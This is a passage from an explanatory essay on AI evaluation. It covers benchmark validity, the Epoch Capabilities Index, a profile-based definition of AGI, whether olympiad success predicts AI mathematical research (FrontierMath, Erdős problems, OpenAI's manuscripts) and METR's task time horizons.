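Campbell and Fiske's table also has a row for tests that share a method, and Desai and colleagues found that sharing a method had a large effect. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched against a correct answer, and free answers marked by an AI model. They then estimated how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified formats only by whether an AI model marked the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

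The second result is weaker than it looks because format and subject largely overlapped in these three groups. Every benchmark marked by an AI model was a refusal test, and only one refusal test used another format. The remaining tests of reasoning and comprehension counted as sharing a format, and the researchers had already found that capability tests agreed with each other across concepts. The three-way comparison is fairer because it splits the reasoning tests between two formats, though it has some of the same overlap.

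Olympiad testers still have reason to consider whether tests share a format. In early 2025, most leading models did very well on the AIME but very badly on the proof contests, although both cover contest mathematics.

### How far the findings reach

Desai and colleagues warn that benchmark authors often describe their concepts vaguely, so weak agreement between two tests may mean that their authors had different concepts in mind. The analysis of individual answers assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, which won't always be true. The researchers also did not remove the effect of general ability before asking whether reasoning and knowledge differ, though they suggest doing this in future. Their results describe one point in time, but eight of the nine main ones held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The ninth pointed the same way but was less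 certain with half the models.

The choice of models may also have hidden differences between concepts, because their sizes ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Similarly, if a school tests children aged 6 to 16 together, the oldest will lead in both arithmetic and spelling, and the two subjects will seem almost the same. The difference would be easier to see among 16-year-olds alone. Splitting the models by release date doesn't solve this, because both halves include small and large models.

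Limits on answer length also affect what a test measures. Desai and colleagues initially allowed 5 tokens for a multiple-choice answer, which leaves most models no room to write out their working. Under that limit, a reasoning test may be closer to a test of what a model already knows.

The researchers left out every benchmark that needs human markers, so the study did not include Olympiad proofs. Its two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, are scored only on the final answer. The models tested included DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Cline later credited with 30 points on the 2026 IMO, but none of the systems with reported perfect scores. The findings are a good reason to distrust the label "reasoning" on a benchmark, but they don't establish whether writing proofs is a separate ability from knowing mathematics.

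### Why AI scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong correlations between benchmarks. AI companies may work on many areas before each release, for instance by buying training data for each area. Or the benchmarks may depend on a common underlying ability, like the one IQ tests are supposed to measure in people. One candidate is the length of text over which a system can keep reasoning coherently.

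Researchers often study such patterns with *factor analysis*, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They concluded that the models' capabilities were better described by three factors than by one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Those models are now well out of date.

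Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a related analysis on newer models in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that two components explained most of the variation in his data. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

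A large general component doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict one. Suppose one team improves a company's models at mathematics and another improves them at translation, and each adds about 15 points a year. After four years the two scores will be almost perfectly correlated, even if the teams worked independently. Ho and colleagues also find that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A model with more training may have become better at reasoning in general, or it may have learned more about each subject separately.

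The two explanations make different predictions about other observations:

| Observation | If a common ability drives the scores | If companies improve each area separately |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives a model extra training in olympiad proofs only | Scores on unrelated tasks also rise | Only mathematics and similar tasks improve |
| Testers use a task that no developer has prepared for | Scores rise at about the usual rate | Scores lag behind |
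| Researchers compare models of the same age and size | Models good at one task still tend to be good at others | Most of the correlation disappears |

The first comparison would be the most convincing, especially if a second copy of the model received the same amount of training on something else. Outsiders can make the third with public data, but a well-run company might do well everywhere simply because it does each job carefully.

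Progress on puzzles from Epoch AI's undisclosed game gives some support to a common ability. But in another Epoch AI benchmark, systems repeatedly play a long strategy board game, and although they play reasonably well from the start, they have shown little or no improvement with practice. So at least one ability that matters a great deal in people, learning from practice, seems not to have risen with the rest. A mixture of the two explanations looks most likely, with some skills carrying over between tasks and companies also working on many tasks directly.

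Even if models share a common ability, it may not be the one psychologists find in people. A factor describes how the members of a particular group differ from each other. Faster cars tend to have larger engines and use more fuel, while faster runners tend to be fitter and have a lower resting pulse. Both groups have something like a speed factor, but studying runners would not explain what makes some cars faster than others.

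People differ in their genes, health and schooling, while models differ in size, training data and release date. Psychologists interpreting a high IQ can assume that the person is able to remember a conversation from yesterday, because nearly everyone can. They have no reason to assume the same of a model. If researchers find a general factor in benchmark scores, they have learned that models differ mainly along one dimension, but they still have to find out what that dimension is.

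### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark results into one number for each model, without requiring an answer to the question of why they correlate. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a formula like the one used earlier to compare olympiad papers, but with a separate slope for each benchmark:

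score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. As before, a model whose capability equals it scores 50%.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard.

The result is an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*. Very weak models score near 0%, very strong ones near 100%, and improvement is most visible in between. The table applies the formula to three of the capabilities in the paper. The easy benchmark is WinoGrande, which tests everyday language understanding and has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The harder benchmark is invented and has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4.

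| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88% | 47% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 93% |

Anyone looking only at WinoGrande would think that little had changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fix WinoGrande's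 values and measure everything else relative to them. The published index uses the same method on a different scale.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, for example, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

1. Model P takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 0.
2. Model Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 2. It also takes a hard benchmark and scores 27%.
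3. If the hard benchmark's slope is 1, Q's score there implies a difficulty of about 3.
4. Model R takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at about 4.

R is therefore 4 units ahead of P. The formula predicts that R would score about 98% on the easy benchmark and P about 5% on the hard one.

But the slope of 1 for the hard benchmark was a guess. With a slope of 2, the hard benchmark's difficulty would be 2.5 and R's capability 3, and these values fit all four scores just as well. Testing another model on both benchmarks could show which slope is right. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark should score about 12% on the hard one if the slope is 1, and about 5% if the slope is 2. This is why the method needs many models that have taken the same benchmarks, and why Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

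### What the index can and cannot tell a tester

The fitted formula, which uses one number per model, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The numbers also agree well with a separate measure from the research organisation METR, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

The index is most useful for tracking change over several years, because it outlasts any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They found that the rate nearly doubled in spring 2024. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

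A user can't work out from GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 what the model can do, how fast it is or what it costs. Two models with the same score may also have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies concentrate on different skills.

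The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and some of its benchmarks contain many errors. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty gives its questions roughly twice the weight. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, because most models score close to zero on them.

A more basic gap for the olympiad is that none of the paper's mathematics benchmarks requires proofs. They include school problems, a mock AIME written by Evan Chen and FrontierMath. The researchers also avoided results from software built around a model for one particular benchmark. Their method would therefore give Gemini 2.5 Pro the same score whether it worked alone or inside Huang and Yang's pipeline, even though its 2025 olympiad result was no medal alone and gold with the pipeline.

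A tester could still use the index to check an olympiad result. If one model scores 40 on a paper and several others with similar capability numbers score about 15, the tester would know to look for an explanation, though the index wouldn't provide one.

### Ten abilities instead of one number

A profile shows each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test results correlate. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

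Each of their ten abilities is worth 10%, so a system that matches the educated adult on all of them scores 100%:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra, geometry and calculus problems | 4% | 10% |
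| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a list of flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall a topic discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
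| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers can hide this weakness by letting a model reread a very long record of earlier work. They consider this inefficient and unlikely to be enough for tasks that build up over days or weeks.

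GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the profile, although it scored only about 16 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO in MathArena's test, too few for bronze. The profile's standard is the mathematics of a well-educated adult, and very few educated adults could win an IMO medal. Full marks for mathematics are worth 10%, so a system that scored 42 in 2026 couldn't get more than GPT-5 did. Olympiad skill might raise the score for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was 3 points short, but going from no medal to a perfect paper could leave the total almost unchanged. Both published scores are also too old to describe the systems of 2026.

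The definition specifies kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best questions available at the time, and developers have no single test to train for. However, two people can test the same model and reach different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

### The choice of weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight every ability equally to reward breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. They publish the score for each ability, so anyone can recalculate the total with different weights. Tripling the weight of memory storage lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to about 48%. Leaving out memory storage, vision, hearing and speed raises it to 73%. The claim that AI is "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends heavily on the choice of weights, which the underlying theory doesn't determine.

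The comparison between the two models is much more secure. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. With results like these, a tester can say that one system is better overall without defending any particular weights. In most pairs of leading systems, though, each will probably be ahead on some abilities, so the ranking will depend on the weights.

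Adding the scores is also only one way to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which would suit a rule that penalizes low scores more than addition does. Multiplying the ten scores, for example, would give both models zero, because each model has at least one score of zero.

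### A human template for machines

The abilities in the definition come from research on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that AI researchers therefore can't revise the underlying theory to suit their systems, but they still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory a system may use, and how to weight and combine the results. The definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

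The template involves choices about what to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a human list of 16 that includes smell and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same human theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 50% on that measure but could reach 100% on the ten-part definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

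It makes sense to base a definition of human-level AI on people, since they are the only agreed example of general intelligence. They are a less convincing guide to how abilities divide up inside a machine. The profile lists knowledge and reasoning separately because the two can be separated in people's test results, but Desai and colleagues couldn't separate them in their 53 models. That may be due to the tests they used, or the two abilities may be much more closely connected in language models than in people.

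Testers could apply Campbell and Fiske's check to the profile to find out whether its ten abilities are distinct. They would measure each ability with at least two kinds of test, on a large group of models of similar size and age. If two reasoning tests still agreed no better with each other than with tests of knowledge, the profile would be counting much the same ability twice.

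## Finding out whether contest success predicts mathematical research

Scores from tests taken at the same time can agree without predicting what a system will do later. Once an AI system reaches gold level at the IMO, mathematicians want to know whether it can help with unsolved problems. This is a question about the olympiad's predictive validity, which two economists have already studied in people.

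### What an olympiad score predicts for people

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the careers of all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO from 1981 to 2000. They looked up each contestant in a database of mathematics doctorates and another of publications and citations, counting both up to 2015. They also recorded who had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and who had given an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

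After adjustment for country and year, each extra point out of 42 at the Olympiad was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Over ten points, this compounds to about 30% more publications and 54% more citations.

Points on the hardest problems seem to be stronger predictors. In Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020), each point on Problem 3 or 6 is associated with a 1.3-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four problems. The gap is small relative to its margin of error, but the appendix shows the same pattern for all six outcomes.

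Medallists who became mathematicians also did better than their colleagues. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who had mathematics doctorates to about 9,000 people with doctorates from ten top-ranked universities. The gold medallists published more and were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal. That ratio depends on very few people, since fewer than a dozen of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal.

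The score is a much weaker predictor of an individual contestant's career. Only about 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Together, score, country and year explain about 14% of the variation in publications.

A high score might also help a career directly, for instance by getting someone into a better university. To check this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above a medal cut-off with those just below it. The better medal made no detectable difference to later research, but the estimates are imprecise. For the chance of a doctorate, they are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 6.3. Still, the results suggest that the score mostly reflects ability the contestants already had, whether natural or gained through practice.

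Contestants from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. (Agarwal and Gaule report 34% and 56% because they read logarithmic differences directly as percentages.) Opportunity may explain the gap, since poorer countries tend to have weaker universities and their graduates may need better-paid work than research. But the contestants may also have differed in how much they cared about mathematics, or in how much they had trained to reach the same score, and the study can't separate these explanations.

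Selection also limits what the study can show. Everyone in it had already made a national team, so the results describe how research output varies among people who are all very good at contests. The comparison with other mathematicians leaves out medallists who never took a doctorate, so it covers only people who chose mathematics.

The link between contest success and research in people also depends on what happens after the contest. A gold medallist who becomes a mathematician spends years at university learning how to do research, whereas an AI system can be given an open problem right after six contest problems. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research includes forming concepts and hypotheses, and that contestants know every IMO problem has a solution. People can learn to work without that assurance during their doctorates, but we can't assume that an AI system has learned to do so.

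### Two views from July 2025

When the first gold-level AI scores came out, Junehyuk Jung thought mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open problems at the frontier of their field, according to South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. Jung, a mathematics professor at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, reasoned that because systems could now solve hard problems in ordinary language, they would be able to work with mathematicians.

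Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was more cautious in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025). He noted that contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI would probably face many of the same obstacles in research as in other jobs: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that some or all of these might be solved soon or might already have been.

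The two views are compatible, because Jung, the only one of the two to give a date, was talking about AI as a tool for mathematicians, while Litt was talking about AI doing research by itself.

The first big claim of success in research was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, reports that the model had taken the answers from the internet. Finding a forgotten proof can save a mathematician a lot of work, but it isn't evidence that a system can produce a new one.

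Real solutions followed within months. When Epoch AI launched a pilot benchmark of open problems in January 2026, its *FrontierMath* noted that AI had already solved several Erdős problems, though it was unclear how significant those problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them.

In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős thought that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as an example of a significant contribution that AI made autonomously.

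Jung's forecast therefore came true within ten months, although a strict marker might not count a discovery made by a company rather than by a mathematician using AI as a tool. Mathematicians were also using AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

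### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard problems written by mathematicians, falls between the olympiad and open research. Its hardest part, Tier 4, includes problems that can take a specialist several days. But somebody already knows the answer to each problem. A system submits its answer, often a number or a formula, for a program to check, and doesn't have to prove it.

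The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The figures aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI changed the problems in between.

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Astra's score of 97.6% means that it solved 40 of the 41 remaining problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

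Faulty problems tend to hold scores down, because a system can find the right answer and get no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one case in which a grading fault denied credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. When Epoch AI retested models on the corrected set, their scores went up but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI had also given every model ten times as many tokens from November 2025, so later systems had longer to work.

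The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Suppose the best system of July 2025 had really solved all 19 of the faulty Tier 4 problems and received no credit for any of them. Its score would still have been only about 43%. Scores were also climbing before the correction:

| System | Tier 4 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best system, July 2025 | About 5% | Original problems |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 13% | Original problems |
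| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | 38% | Original problems, larger token limit |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected problems, larger token limit |

The two middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Another reason for care is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access didn't visibly help GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. There is no such comparison here for Astra.

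### Problems nobody had published solutions to

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran an exercise called First Proof, giving AI developers a week to answer ten research questions from the mathematicians' own unpublished work (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). The mathematicians had solved the questions, but no system could have found the solutions online. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

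OpenAI attempted all ten problems, and *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) credits it with solving five. The rules banned mathematical help from people, but OpenAI's models worked with feedback from experts, so the five solutions are better regarded as joint work by the models and the experts. Scientific American reports that the organisers hadn't expected AI companies to put so much labour into the exercise.

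In Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems, not even the person who sets a problem knows the answer. The first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried and failed several times to prove it. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath* notes that Brian had rated the problem only "Moderately Interesting". By the end of July 2026, AI had solved three of the benchmark's 50 problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

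Three out of 50 is hard to interpret without knowing what each attempt cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), launched in September, gives each AI system one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours, and requires a proof or disproof in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August. He looked for difficult and interesting problems whose solutions, if a person found them, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

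Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. By the Wilson interval, 2 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 10%, and 0 out of 68 with a rate of up to about 5%, so this run alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. But Astra's two successes were repeatable. Counting extra attempts outside the official test, it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four.

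In those extra attempts, Astra also solved three more problems, at a cost of $363 to $1,384 per solution, all over the official limit. The extra spending therefore let Astra produce more research with the same ability, much as opportunity did for Agarwal and Gaule's contestants. But another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

Lean makes the benchmark harder than ordinary research. OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof relied on. A human author can cite such a result. Some of Astra's failures may therefore come from difficulty formalising a proof rather than finding one, so its 3% score is probably lower than the share of these problems it could solve on paper.

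### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the successes into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

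Some of the claims concern the best-known problems in mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function have real part 1/2. The claimed partial result is that none has a real part above 7/8.

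Lean has checked only part of the collection. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, have been checked, while *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The figures are probably consistent, because 42% of the 372 families is about 156, which is close to 162. Even a valid Lean proof doesn't show whether the result is new or important.

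OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, which is a minimum for the share with errors, since nobody could have read 722 research papers so quickly.

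Mathematicians have made slow progress checking the papers, some of which are hard to read. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Lee in *The Conversation*. One of her senior colleagues tried to read the paper on a problem that had long interested him, and said he would have rejected it at once if he had been reviewing it for a journal. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but hasn't endorsed the results.

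Bloom's list provides better evidence, because Bloom chose the 68 problems in August for being, he thought, difficult and interesting, so OpenAI couldn't have picked easy ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release. The 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's 2, since the list counts solutions by anyone, at any cost. But even a few such solutions would have been remarkable a year earlier.

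Litt's contrast between hours and months now looks less important. The model apparently didn't need months to solve problems that had been open for decades, although ChatGPT Pro may do a lot of parallel work in three hours. His point about unclear rewards has held up better. Developers can train and test models on proofs because a proof is either valid or not, but much of a mathematician's work has no such check.

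### Did the contest forecast the research?

A barometer can forecast rain without causing it, because a change in the weather affects both. Olympiad and research results may also share a cause. If the longer, parallel reasoning behind OpenAI's 2025 score also helps with open problems, a company that improves that reasoning should make progress on both olympiad and open problems, even if it never enters a contest.

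The timing supports a common cause. OpenAI reported research results in 2026, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had also announced advances in mathematics. All three companies had been building larger and better reasoning models for every kind of task.

The contest can still be useful for forecasting despite common progress. In July 2025, the best AI scores were 35 out of 42 at the IMO but only about 5% on Tier 4. A forecaster who looked only at Tier 4, the more research-like test, could easily have concluded that AI was years away from solving open problems. Jung looked at the olympiad and was right, but as a DeepMind visitor he may also have known more than the public did, so his success isn't a clean test of what people could have predicted from the contest alone.

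A proper test would compare many systems of similar general capability and check whether those with higher IMO scores later did better research, much as Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants while allowing for country and year. This is no longer possible with the leading systems, because nearly all score close to the maximum of 42. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, yet both scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, solving none of Bloom's problems within the budget.

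Mathematical ability also seems to vary somewhat independently of general capability. On Epoch AI's indexes, Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 166 overall, but its 164 for software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. General progress is therefore probably not the whole common cause.

The evidence is a single case in which AI reached gold level and significant research results followed within a year. That is enough to reject the idea that olympiad success has no connection with research, but not to estimate how much a given score should raise expectations or how long the delay would be for another kind of contest.

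### Choosing a problem and judging its importance

In First Proof and both of Epoch AI's open-problem benchmarks, the AI system received a precise question. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, invent concepts that make them easier to answer, and recognise when a small result matters. A doctoral student who chooses badly can lose three years on a hopeless problem, or end up with nothing worth publishing because the problem was trivial.

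Choosing good problems takes judgement, and experts disagree. Bloom expected every mathematician to look at some problem on a list like his and think "why on earth did they include that?" In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who reviews problems for the organisation's open-problem benchmark, said that the bottleneck was coming up with problems and that AI systems weren't very good at finding suitable ones. But he was looking for an unusual kind of problem, one that was unsolved and interesting and whose solution a program could check.

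Building theory is a separate skill. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. Bloom hoped that many of the benchmark's problems would be hard enough to force AI to invent new techniques. The October manuscripts may contain some, but mathematicians will have to understand the proofs before they can tell.

Terence Tao expects the two kinds of work to stay divided for some time. Willison (2026) quotes an article about Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split up complex problems, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work.

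Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that some mathematicians worry a proof nobody understands may settle a question without doing much for mathematics, because struggling with a hard problem often produces new techniques and reveals links between fields. A solution can still lead to new work, however it was found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the unit-distance disproof has already inspired further developments. That is the company's own assessment, but others can check it by looking at who builds on the proof.

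Problem choice may also matter less to a machine. People choose carefully because they can attempt so few problems, whereas OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000. For ten earlier results, announced in August, OpenAI put the total token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, according to the announcement reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At that price, a system can try every problem on a list instead of guessing which are within reach.

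This argument works for finding solvable problems but not for finding important ones. Somebody still had to write the list, and mathematicians now have hundreds of manuscripts and too little time to read them. A system that could correctly pick out the ten most important would save them a lot of work.

Testers could measure the ability to pose research problems directly by asking AI systems and mathematicians to propose new conjectures in the same field, then having other experts rank them without knowing who wrote which. They could also wait five years and count how many other researchers had worked on each conjecture. Neither method is as exact as marking six olympiad proofs for a total of 42 points. But a system that did well on both would have shown a research ability that the olympiad doesn't test, since the Jury chooses the problems.

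## Identifying what an olympiad score leaves out

An IMO problem gives a contestant all the information she needs in a few lines of text. She knows that a solution exists and that people can find it in an afternoon, and the markers have a recognised standard for judging her proof. Most paid work is different. Suppose a manager asks an employee to find out why customers in the north are leaving and to do something about it. The employee has to decide whom to ask, read charts and scanned invoices, and learn two unfamiliar programs. After three weeks she may discover that customers only seemed to be leaving because the company changed how it counts them.

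A perfect olympiad score is weak evidence of how well an AI system would do this job. Researchers have built separate tests for long tasks, learning, vision, computer use and messy work. Results on some of them changed so fast in 2026 that spring findings were out of date by autumn.

### How METR measures the length of a task

IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. METR compares AI systems on longer work by their *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

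The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, ran each AI system about eight times on each task, and fitted this formula:

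chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- t is the time that people who succeed at the task typically take.
- h is the system's 50% time horizon.
- β (beta) sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
- σ (sigma) turns any number x into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier comparison of olympiad papers, with human time in place of a difficulty rating.

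Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. Those two numbers are enough to work out the rest of the curve. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and the natural logarithm of 12 hours divided by 70 minutes is about 2.33, so β is 1.39 / 2.33, or about 0.59. For an eight-hour task, ln 12 − ln 8 is about 0.41, so the curve gives a success rate of σ(0.59 × 0.41), or about 56%.

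| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

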